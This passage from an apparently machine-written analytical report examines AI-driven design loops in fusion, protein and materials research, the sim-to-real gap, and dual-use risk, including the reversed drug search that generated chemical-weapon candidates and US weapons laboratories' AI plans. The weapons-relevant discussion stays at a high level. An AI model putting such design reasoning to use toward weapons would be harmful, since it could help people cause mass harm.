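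These results probably understate how well a late-2026 model would run MADA, because the physics projects were open-ended, while MADA's agents have narrow tools and a defined objective. Claude Opus 5.5 had three attempts at each project and passed at least once on 44.6 percent of them, so a human expert who could recognize a successful attempt would raise the success rate from 27 to almost 45 percent.

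Stronger models can probably handle more of the routine approvals, such as those for small batches that resemble earlier ones. Human review is still most justified at the start, when the agent turns the request into an objective, and before the largest batches. To test this directly, researchers could run the same campaign on a current model with and without checkpoints and compare the number of wasted runs.

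## From a simulated design to a physical test

A correctly run simulation shows how a design behaves under the simulator's equations. The built design may perform much worse because things those equations leave out also affect it. This difference is often called the sim-to-real gap. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an open problem and warn that many simulations are only crude approximations of the physical process.

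### Why a quiet blade can turn out loud

Suppose the best fan blade makes 55 decibels of noise in the simulator but 59 when the company builds and measures it. The extra 4 decibels could have several causes.

The simulator may leave out some of the physics. It might model the blade as rigid and the incoming air as smooth, while the real blade bends at speed and a wire guard in front of it disturbs the air. The resulting error affects every copy of the blade, so building more copies and averaging their results won't remove it.

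Manufacturing also has limited precision. If the serrations come out too deep or too shallow by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ, then

average noise ≈ J(x) + ½ J″(x) τ²

Here J(x) is the noise of a blade built exactly as designed, and J″(x) is the curvature, which measures how steeply the noise rises on either side of the best depth. If τ is 0.3 millimetres, a blade designed for 55 decibels with a curvature of 40 decibels per square millimetre will average 56.8 decibels, while one designed for 56 decibels with a curvature of 4 will average 56.2. The second design is better, but an optimizer that ignores manufacturing errors will pick the first. Developers can avoid this by simulating several slightly inaccurate copies of each design and using their average score.

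Materials vary as well. A batch of plastic that contains moisture or recycled filler can be softer than specified, so blades made from it bend more. The company might approve a blade made from one batch and then get complaints about blades made from the next.

Finally, the measurement may be wrong. If repeated readings of one blade vary with a standard deviation of 1 decibel, a single reading of each of two blades can't reliably show which is quieter if they differ by only half a decibel. The company would need about 32 readings of each blade to make that difference twice as large as its standard error. Even then, a badly calibrated microphone would give the wrong noise level every time.

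Weapons laboratories face the same gap, which is one reason they need physical tests such as the Aires Tide flight tests.

### Laboratories that close the loop

In an automated laboratory, the agent can call a physical experiment as it would any other tool. Software converts the design into instructions for the instruments, robots move the samples between them, and the measurements go back to the model. In a remotely operated laboratory, the customer sends the instructions over the internet.

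Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a shift from narrow, hand-tuned laboratories to ones where shared software coordinates many instruments and can restart an interrupted campaign. The main progress so far has been in getting equipment to work together. Investments include about half a billion dollars in Lila Sciences and a first round of $300 million for Periodic Labs. Several of the best-funded projects have published little peer-reviewed evidence.

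### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders. Its robots mix ingredients, heat them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays. Software proposes recipes based on published ones, identifies each product from its X-ray pattern and revises the recipes that fail. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

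In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predicted compounds had different metal atoms in fixed, regular positions. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the critics argued, the atoms had probably mixed at random over those positions, which would make the product an already known disordered material. The predictions had left out this kind of disorder, and the automated analysis was too crude to detect it.

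Part of the argument was later conceded in a published correction. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that the compounds were new to the prediction platform rather than to science, and that the correction removed one compound that had leaked from the training data.

The dispute was mainly about what the powders were, not whether robots could make them. An automated laboratory that misidentifies its products can be worse than a slow one, because each wrong result influences which recipe it tries next. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues now consider it harder to verify a candidate discovery than to produce one.

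### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

A later project chose a result that was much easier to measure. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a remotely operated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients instead of in living cells. The test protein glows, so an instrument can measure the amount from its brightness.

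GPT-5 designed the experiments for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested up to 78 mixtures, four times each, alongside controls. Before a plate could run, a program checked that the ingredients were available, the volumes were allowed and the controls were in place. Robots then filled the plates, incubated them and measured the glow. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. Only two plates had fundamental design errors, one of them caused by a unit conversion mistake.

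The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698. About half of this saving came from a cheaper mixture and half from a 27 percent higher yield. A rough calculation from the published prices suggests that more than four-fifths of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA than the earlier group had. The protocol fixed both amounts, so GPT-5's contribution was probably to find other ingredients that kept the yield high. Staff also improved the extract and DNA during the project, so the 40 percent saving reflects their work as well as the model's. The comparison used the earlier group's published yield instead of a new side-by-side test.

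The project also showed that one physical test can be a poor guide to another:

| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (grams per litre) | Yield in 384-well plates (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | $698 | 2.39 | About 0.25 |
| Cheapest new mixture | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| New mixture that did well in both | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |

The mixture that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest plate yield of the six finalists. The researchers think results in plates and tubes probably differ mainly because oxygen reaches the liquid less easily in a small well. A loop that relied only on plate results might have discarded this mixture. Smith and colleagues avoided that by retesting a varied selection of good mixtures in larger wells and, by hand, in tubes.

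Judging designs in advance was less useful. In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and scored each proposal, but some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores. Costs kept falling in the next two rounds, when the team picked valid designs at random.

It is unclear how widely the result applies. When the team used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six had yields visible in a standard laboratory test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the gains still need to be shown for other proteins and other cell-free systems.

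### How many designed proteins work

In November 2026, OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that its newer models had helped design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* explains that the task is to find a three-dimensional shape that will do a particular job, and then a sequence of chemical building blocks that will fold into that shape. For the main test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five medical targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the results of this test and of several easier ones:

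| Task | Proteins tested | Proteins that bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes for five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New sequences for three new shapes | 107 | 14 | 13% |
| New sequences for known binding proteins | 189 | 109 | 58% |
| Fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, redesigned | 272 | 179 | 66% |
| Six small antibodies with redesigned binding loops | 182 | 128 | 70% |

The success rate was much higher when the model started from a protein that already worked. It also varied between the five targets in the main test, from 18 successes for one to a single success for another.

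Whether 11 percent is good enough depends on the cost of a test. If each design has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n designs works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a success rate p of 11 percent, testing 20 designs gives a 90 percent chance of at least one success. For the hardest target, the same chance would take almost 150 designs, assuming that the laboratory tested the same number of designs for each of the five targets. A laboratory that handles hundreds of proteins at once can accept that success rate, but a company that has to build an expensive prototype for every design can't.

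GPT-6.2 also did not achieve the 11 percent success rate alone. A specialized model supplied the sequences for the new shapes, and others helped choose which candidates to make. An earlier study of RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, reported higher rates, but Infobae notes that such figures depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and how they define binding.

Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. As evidence against this, OpenAI points to two sequences the model proposed for one new shape. They differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. That makes simple copying less likely, but it is only one example. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine, which must be safe and effective in patients.

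### Skills that are hard to write down

Someone with a good design may still be unable to make it work because they lack *tacit knowledge*. This is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as recognizing by feel that a part is slightly out of line. The philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s.

In a well-known 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins found that none of the British laboratories he looked at had managed to copy a new type of gas laser from written instructions alone. Every group that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one. Some important details were missing from the papers because the original builders didn't know they mattered.

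Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this argument to nuclear weapons in 1995, drawing partly on interviews with US weapons designers. They argued that designers rely on judgement gained from past tests, and that countries with information from an earlier programme still had to work out a great deal for themselves. On this view, a stolen or computer-generated design is only part of what a new programme needs. However, several of those countries eventually succeeded. Having to develop tacit knowledge made their programmes slower and more expensive, but it did not stop a state that had enough time, money and skilled people.

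AI guidance and automation may now reduce this obstacle. A model can give advice that once required an experienced colleague. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 extra ingredients for the protein mixture, and several were used in the best versions. It proposed some of them before it had seen the paper that showed their value. Earlier work had shown the model improving laboratory procedures, and Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) presented that result as a step towards a larger role for AI in experiments.

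Automation can also let laboratories sell practical skill as a service. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedures once, and the laboratory could then repeat them thousands of times. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that the company now has an agent that takes an experimental procedure in plain language and immediately quotes a price for running it. A customer with little practical skill could get a competently run experiment if the laboratory approves both the customer and the order.

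The same project still relied on skilled people. Early in the work, GPT-5 detected that results from supposedly identical reactions varied by more than 40 percent. Ginkgo's staff tested the ingredient solutions by hand, found that some were forming solids or dispensing inaccurately, and changed them. Typical variation then fell to 17 percent. OpenAI says that practical details still need experienced operators. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders that R&D World cites, only 1 percent saw AI delivering value in hands-on laboratory work, compared with 54 percent for regulatory documents.

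The evidence that tacit knowledge matters less is therefore strongest for standardized work, such as moving small amounts of liquid between plates. It is much weaker for building an unfamiliar device, where no laboratory has yet turned the necessary skills into a routine. King still lists tacit understanding of experiments as an advantage of human scientists.

### How much time faster design saves

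Testing often takes much longer than design. If a project needs N rounds, each with a design time d and a time t for building and testing, its total length is

T = N(d + t)

Suppose a fan project needs five rounds, each with 4 weeks of design and 16 weeks of building and testing. The table shows the effect of adding one improvement after another.

| | Rounds | Design per round | Building and testing per round | Total |
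|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 5 | 4 weeks | 16 weeks | 100 weeks |
| Design ten times faster | 5 | 0.4 weeks | 16 weeks | 82 weeks |
| Better designs, so fewer rounds | 3 | 0.4 weeks | 16 weeks | 49 weeks |
| Testing twice as fast | 3 | 0.4 weeks | 8 weeks | 25 weeks |

Making design ten times faster shortens the project by only 18 percent, and even instant design would leave 80 weeks of building and testing. Cutting two rounds saves far more time, so a loop may help most by preventing failed prototypes. But if faster design leads the company to build more weak candidates and the project grows to seven rounds, it will take 115 weeks, longer than without AI.

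Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) make the same point about research in general in *Science at the Frontier*, arguing that faster work on some tasks may add little if other essential tasks remain slow. They found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Even so, 98 percent of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

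Tomašev and colleagues warn that producing ideas faster may just lengthen the queue of ideas waiting for laboratory tests. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

One response is to choose tests more carefully. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends weighing how plausible a candidate is, what it costs to examine and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Another response is to make testing cheaper. The cost of genome sequencing, for example, has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

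Tomašev and colleagues note that a proposed drug molecule may still need a decade of clinical testing, which depends on finding enough volunteers. If a company spends one year designing a drug and ten years testing it, making the design work ten times faster shortens the project by about 8 percent. At Ginkgo, by contrast, most reactions took 20 hours and hundreds ran at the same time, so the model could learn from thousands of physical results within a few months.

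## Why the same loop can serve peaceful or weapons work

A loop that designs fusion capsules and one that designs protein mixtures go through much the same steps. The argument that such a loop could also help design weapons runs as follows:

1. The search procedure works the same way whatever the objective means.
2. The user can easily replace the objective.
3. Some peaceful and military problems share the same physics, chemistry or biology.
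4. A loop that does well at a peaceful problem will therefore do well at a related military one.

The three premises are largely true, though each has exceptions. The conclusion is weaker because it leaves out much of what a weapons project needs.

### Whether the search depends on meaning

A conventional optimizer has no information about what its score measures. Expected improvement, for example, uses only a predicted score and an uncertainty. Searching for the loudest fan instead of the quietest takes one small change, because

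max J(x) = −min(−J(x))

where J(x) is the noise of blade x. Software that can only minimize a score will maximize it if someone puts a minus sign in front. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for finding cancer drugs, describes programs that generate molecules as similarly "indifferent to the sign of the objective". MADA also ran in both directions when it first minimized and then maximized the growth of jets.

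Language models are a partial exception, because some of their advantage comes from information about the specific problem. Grosskopf and colleagues attribute URSA's lead over Bayesian optimization partly to published literature and the fusion knowledge in the model's training. A loop built around a language model should therefore transfer best to military problems with a large open literature. Where the key results are secret, it may do no better than a conventional optimizer, which still works but usually needs more simulator runs.

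Secrecy is only a partial barrier, though. Published work on a related problem can still help, as it probably did in URSA's fusion study. A weapons laboratory can also give its classified documents to a model running on its own computers.

### Reversing a drug search

The best-known evidence that a user can easily replace the objective comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. The organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how someone might misuse its software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes what Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues did in response.

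The company's program generates molecules and scores them with models trained on earlier measurements. Normally a molecule gains points for a predicted effect on a disease and loses points for predicted toxicity. For the talk, the team rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours, on a 2015 Mac, the program produced about 40,000 candidates that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the models predicted would be even more toxic. The team made none of them and decided not to narrow the list further. Their paper, published in 2022, withheld the details of the method.

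*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* distinguishes between showing that the program was easy to redirect and then produced many candidates, and showing that those candidates were toxic. The experiment showed only the first, though news coverage often conflated the two. The new molecules were unlike most of those the toxicity model had trained on, and surrogate models tend to fail on unfamiliar molecules. Many of the 40,000 candidates may therefore be much less dangerous than predicted.

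The scores had some meaning, however. The program rediscovered known weapons that were absent from its training data, although the team had steered it towards molecules of that general type.

The reversal was easy because the company had already built a model of toxicity to help it avoid toxic compounds. Better prediction of side effects makes medicines safer, but it also makes a reversed search more accurate. Searching for a property that nobody has modelled takes much more work. The fan company could search for the loudest possible blade today because its simulator already computes noise. If the simulator treats every blade as rigid, though, the company could not use it to find the blade that breaks most easily.

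MADA has the same limitation. Menon and colleagues can switch it from a simulator to a surrogate without changing the design agent's logic. But the agent gets its scores from a program written for the particular application, so someone has to write a new program for each new problem.

Reversing a single score to reward toxicity also doesn't fully specify a weapon. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* points out that drug developers have to consider stability, raw materials and large-scale manufacturing. Weapons have practical requirements of their own, which the reversed score doesn't address.

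### How much science the two sides share

Peaceful and military projects can overlap in several ways, and they differ in how much the user has to change.

| Relationship | Example | What changes in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Same objective, different customer | A quiet blade for an office fan or a surveillance drone | Almost nothing |
| Opposite objective | Drug software that rewards toxicity instead of penalizing it | The sign of one term |
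| Same physics, different objective | Fusion experiments for energy or for stockpile research | The objective, and often the data and the conditions simulated |

Military use is hardest to detect with the quiet blade, because the prompts, the simulations and the winning design could all look the same whether the buyer is civilian or military.

Fusion research for weapons and for energy can share institutions and resources. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, funds the National Ignition Facility at Lawrence Livermore. Experiments there support stockpile research and have also provided the strongest evidence that laser fusion might one day supply energy. Shachar and colleagues present MADA as a tool for fusion energy, but they developed it at a weapons laboratory that can use the same supercomputers, software and staff for energy or weapons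 research.

The two programmes still have different goals. A power plant would need to fire several cheap capsules a second, each releasing far more energy than the laser uses. Stockpile researchers need experiments that test their understanding of matter under extreme conditions. A fusion capsule is also not a weapon, because it does nothing without a building-sized laser. The programmes mainly share skills, software and measurements.

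Medicine and weapons can share biology more directly. Urbina told Scientific American that his company had earlier used the program to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as one known chemical weapon. Discoveries about weapons have also helped medicine. Asimov Press reports that researchers found a First World War gas had lowered soldiers' white blood cell counts, which made it a promising starting point for treating some blood cancers.

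Tomašev and colleagues claim more broadly that the knowledge behind gene therapy could help someone engineer a pathogen. This is plausible, but shared knowledge does not guarantee that the same model or dataset is useful for both. For instance, a model that predicts whether a protein will bind to a target may contain no information about how an organism spreads.

### What a weapons project would have to add

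A loop's planning, tool calls and job scheduling carry over to a new problem almost unchanged. Its simulator may not, even if the equations are the same. King distinguishes three kinds of work on a simulator:

- *Verification* checks that the program solves its equations correctly.
- *Calibration* adjusts uncertain values, such as the stiffness of a plastic, until the results match measurements.
- *Validation* compares predictions with independent measurements that played no part in the calibration.

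Much of the verification carries over, but validation applies only to the conditions that someone has tested. A standard way to write this is

measured result = S(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

where S(x, θ) is the simulator's result for design x, θ stands for the calibrated values and δ(x) is the *model discrepancy*, the error that remains even with the best possible θ. Researchers can estimate δ(x) only from physical tests of similar designs. If a fan company has tested its simulator at 3,000 revolutions a minute, it doesn't know the discrepancy at 30,000.

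Ignoring δ(x) can also spoil the calibration. Suppose the simulator leaves out blade bending. Software can still match the old noise measurements by choosing a false value for another property, such as surface roughness. The simulator then looks accurate until someone tries a longer blade. King warns that calibration can make a model with the wrong structure fit the data.

For nuclear weapons, the most relevant measurements come from past test programmes, and governments keep many of them secret. A group with a copy of a laboratory's agents but not its data would have no good way to estimate how far its simulations differ from real results. It would also lack test facilities and controlled materials, which computing cannot replace. A state laboratory may already have the data, facilities and materials.

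Someone also has to know which quantity to optimize. In the MADA and URSA studies, people chose the objective before the search began. If a user picks the wrong quantity, the search can optimize it well and still produce a useless result.

Language models may reduce this last obstacle. Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models, unlike search engines, can point out variables the user did not know to ask about. Tomašev and colleagues regard specialist expertise, including tacit knowledge, as a historical safeguard that AI scientists may weaken. But the quality of a model's advice on what to measure depends on its knowledge, which is likely to be most limited where the important results are secret.

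A loop that does well at a peaceful problem will probably do well at a related military one, provided its user can also supply a validated simulator, suitable data, a way to test the result and a well-chosen objective.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that almost all technology is dual use, so the label gives policymakers very little information. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, agree that most research has some aspect that people could misuse. They also note that some experts feared 3D printing would let people make restricted equipment for chemical or biological weapons, but the technology had not developed that way by 2022. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) adds that institutions sometimes use "dual use" as an accusation against researchers, or to justify broad restrictions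 without careful analysis.

These are good reasons not to treat every research loop as a weapons risk, but tools differ greatly in how much they could contribute to harm. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, focuses on tools that help design, engineer or optimize biological systems and gives much less attention to tools for classification or quality control. Loops in general can be assessed the same way, by asking how much a user would have to change, how much harm the result could do, and who could already achieve it by other means. A fan-blade loop raises little concern on any of these counts, even though an army could use the blade.

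A second objection is that the information is already public. Brackmann and colleagues note that methods for making traditional chemical weapons are known and partly published, so using them would be easier than developing something new. On this view, Urbina's 40,000 candidates add little to the danger. An AI-designed chemical would also still be covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies to any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon.

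Public information still takes work to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that AI systems can lower the expertise barrier by combining and interpreting complex material and by tailoring advice to a particular activity. This might help a novice a great deal, though it does little for an expert who already understands the papers. A research loop can also go beyond public information by running a simulator on a new design, which gives a result that may not exist in any paper.

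The third objection, that materials and practical work are the real obstacle, has the most historical support. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that things that seem possible in theory have repeatedly proved impossible in practice. She considered new rules premature until someone showed that the software could readily help develop a weapon. Asimov Press similarly argues that because AI design alone has not produced miracle drugs, it probably won't produce catastrophic poisons in the near future either.

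The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because drug development is slow partly due to the need to prove that a drug is safe and effective and to win approval. A secret weapons project would skip those steps, although it would have to get around controls on materials. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University, also quoted by Scientific American, replied that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons project.

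The calculation below uses invented numbers to show why both sides can be right. Suppose a project succeeds only if it finds a workable design and completes everything else, such as obtaining materials and building the device. If these two outcomes are independent, the project's chance of success is the product of their chances.

| | Small group | State programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a workable design without a loop | 10% | 60% |
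| Chance of a workable design with a loop | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of completing everything else | 2% | 80% |
| Overall chance without a loop | 0.2% | 48% |
| Overall chance with a loop | 1.8% | 72% |

The small group's chance rises ninefold but remains below 2 percent, because the group still lacks the materials. The state's chance rises by only half, but that adds 24 percentage points. The need for materials therefore limits what a loop can do for people who lack them, but it is much less reassuring about governments that have them. The table excludes any help from the loop with the rest of the project. Help with laboratory work, for example, would make the gains larger.

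### Lower barriers and higher ceilings

The two columns correspond to a distinction policy writers often make between *lowering the barrier*, which lets more people do what experts can already do, and *raising the ceiling*, which lets experts do something new or do existing work much better. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an AI system can lower the barrier without advancing science, by reducing the expertise needed to use existing tools.

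In 2023, Sandbrink expected language models mainly to lower barriers in biology and specialized design tools mainly to raise the ceiling. Combining them could do both:

| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without biological design tools | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can use existing capabilities |
| With biological design tools | The most capable groups can do more | More people can use the new capabilities |

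A research loop belongs in the bottom right corner because it uses a language model to run specialized tools. In the fan example, an apprentice who can't operate the simulator could catch up with existing practice by asking for a quiet blade in plain English. An experienced acoustics engineer could use the same loop to search thousands of unusual shapes, and may go beyond existing practice.

Sandbrink also expected automation to reduce the number of people a project needs. The difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, so smaller teams could make such a programme easier to hide. Fewer people would also be in a position to object. Urbina's team stopped because its members felt uneasy about the work, and Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that this intuition was right.

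Resources matter as much as expertise. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* divides potential misusers of chemical design software into three groups. Low-resource users are ordinary people with no specialist training or equipment. Moderate-resource users are committed, fairly knowledgeable individuals or small groups with some access to laboratories or powerful computers. High-resource users are states and comparable organizations that can recruit experts and work for years. Removing dangerous data from a public tool may do more to stop the first two groups, because states may be able to recreate restricted datasets and models themselves.

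Whether AI can increase the maximum possible harm is more controversial. Many of the virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* doubted that AI tools could design worse pathogens. They argued that nature is better at this than people, and that scientists cannot do it routinely. They also struggled to see why someone planning harm would choose AI when other methods already exist.

The interviews took place in or before mid-2025, and some participants expected the tools to improve. Their strongest point is about biology, where evolution has already tested vast numbers of designs. It is weaker for fusion or materials research, where no natural process has tested designs on a comparable scale and simulators can test many that nobody has built. Raising the ceiling can also mean making a weapon's effects more predictable. Sandbrink notes that the United States left its biological weapons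 out of its war plans in the 1960s, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops. A state might find such weapons more attractive if it could control their effects.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI systems now match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It remains uncertain how much this changes the real risk, because producing weapons also involves material obstacles, and studies that measure how much AI helps people make weapons are difficult to run.

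### A warning from URSA's developers

Grosskopf and colleagues warn in their own paper that systems like URSA could contribute to destructive technologies, and they describe an arms-race dilemma in which competition discourages restraint. The warning carries some weight because they build these systems at a nuclear weapons laboratory, but it is a judgement about the future that none of their experiments tested.

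In a simple game theory model of the dilemma, countries A and B each decide whether to use research loops for new weapons. The numbers are country A's rankings of the four outcomes, with 4 as the best. Country B ranks them in the same way from its own side.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 1 |
| A goes ahead | 4 | 2 |

A does better by going ahead, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 although both would have preferred 3. A promise to hold back is not enough, because each country gains by breaking it. An agreement would need penalties large enough to make holding back the better choice.

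The ranking may be wrong. If A would rather have mutual restraint than a lead, the 3 and the 4 swap, and holding back becomes A's best choice as long as it trusts B to do the same. The countries would then need reliable information about each other more than penalties.

Dual use makes it hard for a country to know what its rival's research loops are for. An inspector can count missiles but may not be able to tell whether a supercomputer running fusion simulations is being used for energy research, nuclear stockpile research or both. Brackmann and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention has a system for verifying compliance, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none. A country that can't tell what its rival is doing may assume the worst and go ahead with its own weapons work, even if both countries would have preferred to hold back.

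## Use in state weapons laboratories

US nuclear weapons laboratories run commercial AI models on classified computers, and the US government wants AI agents to help design both nuclear and conventional weapons. The public evidence comes mostly from press releases, planning documents and interviews with officials, so it covers aims much better than results. The best-documented project produced a test vehicle rather than a weapon.

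### OpenAI's model on a classified supercomputer

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights, the numbers a computer needs to run a model, for OpenAI's o3. Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research. By August, the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network so that scientists could also use it for weapons work.

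Los Alamos shares the machine with Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) has announced planned uses that include studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats.

The classified network gives the model access to nuclear test results that outsiders lack. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests, the last in 1992, and Vox reports that the results are now training data for AI. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that staff can simulate a weapon with a chosen defect and "blow it up 1000 different ways". Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, also hopes to improve the weapons, for example with explosives that are safer to handle and parts that are cheaper to make.

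Scientists type questions to the model from their desktops, much as the public uses ChatGPT, which is not a research loop. Neither Vox nor the laboratory describes an agent that works through a warhead design by itself. An official named Beck told a Senate committee in writing that the nuclear weapons agency uses AI to maintain and modernize every current warhead (Washington Times, 2025). But "AI" could mean anything from software that inspects parts to an agent that proposes designs, so the statement doesn't show how much the AI does alone.

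### The weapons aims of the Genesis Mission

The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), issued on 24 November 2025, directs the Energy Department to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories. The platform is to include AI agents that explore design spaces, evaluate experiments and automate workflows, which is close to a definition of a research loop. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It refers to national security sites and production plants but does not mention nuclear weapons.

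The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme, was more explicit a week later in a notice asking companies and universities for ideas. NNSA (2025) described its part of the mission as including "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" and said it wanted partners to help develop self-improving AI models for physics and engineering.

The Energy Department published its first 26 Genesis challenges in February 2026. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven that focus on nuclear weapons and national security. Several of these are defensive, such as tracing nuclear material to its source or spotting signs of smuggling. Another would speed up the handover from the groups that design weapons to those that produce them.

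The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a later, expanded list, is the clearest public statement of what the government wants from agents in weapons design. The department and the Pentagon plan to use them to design components and complete systems, both conventional and nuclear. Agents would turn requirements into simulation setups, build meshes, design informative tests and pick out the results that experts most need to see. MADA's agents already do much of this for fusion and shock physics, with funding from an NNSA computing programme, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Under the plan, human designers would monitor and steer the work, and the software would record the reasons for each choice.

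The department expects this to cut development "from years to months". A separate entry describes automated laboratories that would develop materials for nuclear weapons in days instead of months. Both figures are targets, and both include testing and certification, which faster software alone can't complete.

NNSA's weapons office is paying Amazon's cloud business $10 million for a classified pilot project, according to spending records cited in FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. The agency has since approved its first cloud system for secret nuclear data. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes NNSA head Brandon Williams as saying at an Amazon event that his job within Genesis was "to run the dark side of that". He also said that the government could no longer set the pace in computing and had to keep up with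 industry.

### Aires Tide

In June 2026, NNSA announced the mission's first product, Aires Tide, a cone-shaped, 3D-printed vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. It carries instruments but no explosive. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* calls it a concept demonstrator not meant for production.

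Williams describes the design process in some detail in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026):

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Setting the requirements for the vehicle and its payload | Engineers |
| Generating thousands of first options | A commercial AI model |
| Narrowing them down | Simulations on Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer |
| Refining the design over repeated rounds | Engineers and the AI model together |
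| Choosing the final design and checking it against the requirements | Engineers |

AI tools worked out the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put sensors and power connections, and helped it withstand heat and stress. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that his team had connected the AI to its simulation software. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without overheating. The AI then ran simulations, compared the results and offered several options.

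These accounts describe every part of a research loop except reading the literature, but the loop was not very autonomous. Williams writes that the vehicle's principal designer was a machine, but Turner describes a system that answered specific requests from engineers. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the engineers were closer to collaborators than to observers.

Part of the difficulty was organizational. Turner said that the technology and mechanical engineering were less of a problem than moving design files between laboratories in different places.

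The team tested the vehicle in May at Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah. NNSA (2026) reports two successful drops from 32,000 feet. SIGNAL Media adds that both test vehicles were smaller versions released from a balloon, and that the team recovered one. Sandia National Laboratories says the vehicle dropped on 19 May was half scale. The full-size vehicle, 11 feet tall, went on display in Washington.

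The drops tested whether the vehicle flew stably and whether its sensors and radio link worked, but they could not reproduce the heat of a real flight. Even without air resistance, an object falling 32,000 feet reaches only about 440 metres a second, while the warhead of a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7 kilometres a second. The public evidence that the design could survive such a flight therefore comes mainly from simulation.

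### How much faster and cheaper

NNSA says the project was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing. Dates published by Sandia National Laboratories suggest a smaller gain in speed. Its researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, work that Sandia says would normally take about two years.

| Period counted | Length | Speed-up compared with two years |
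|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 5 months | 4.8 times |
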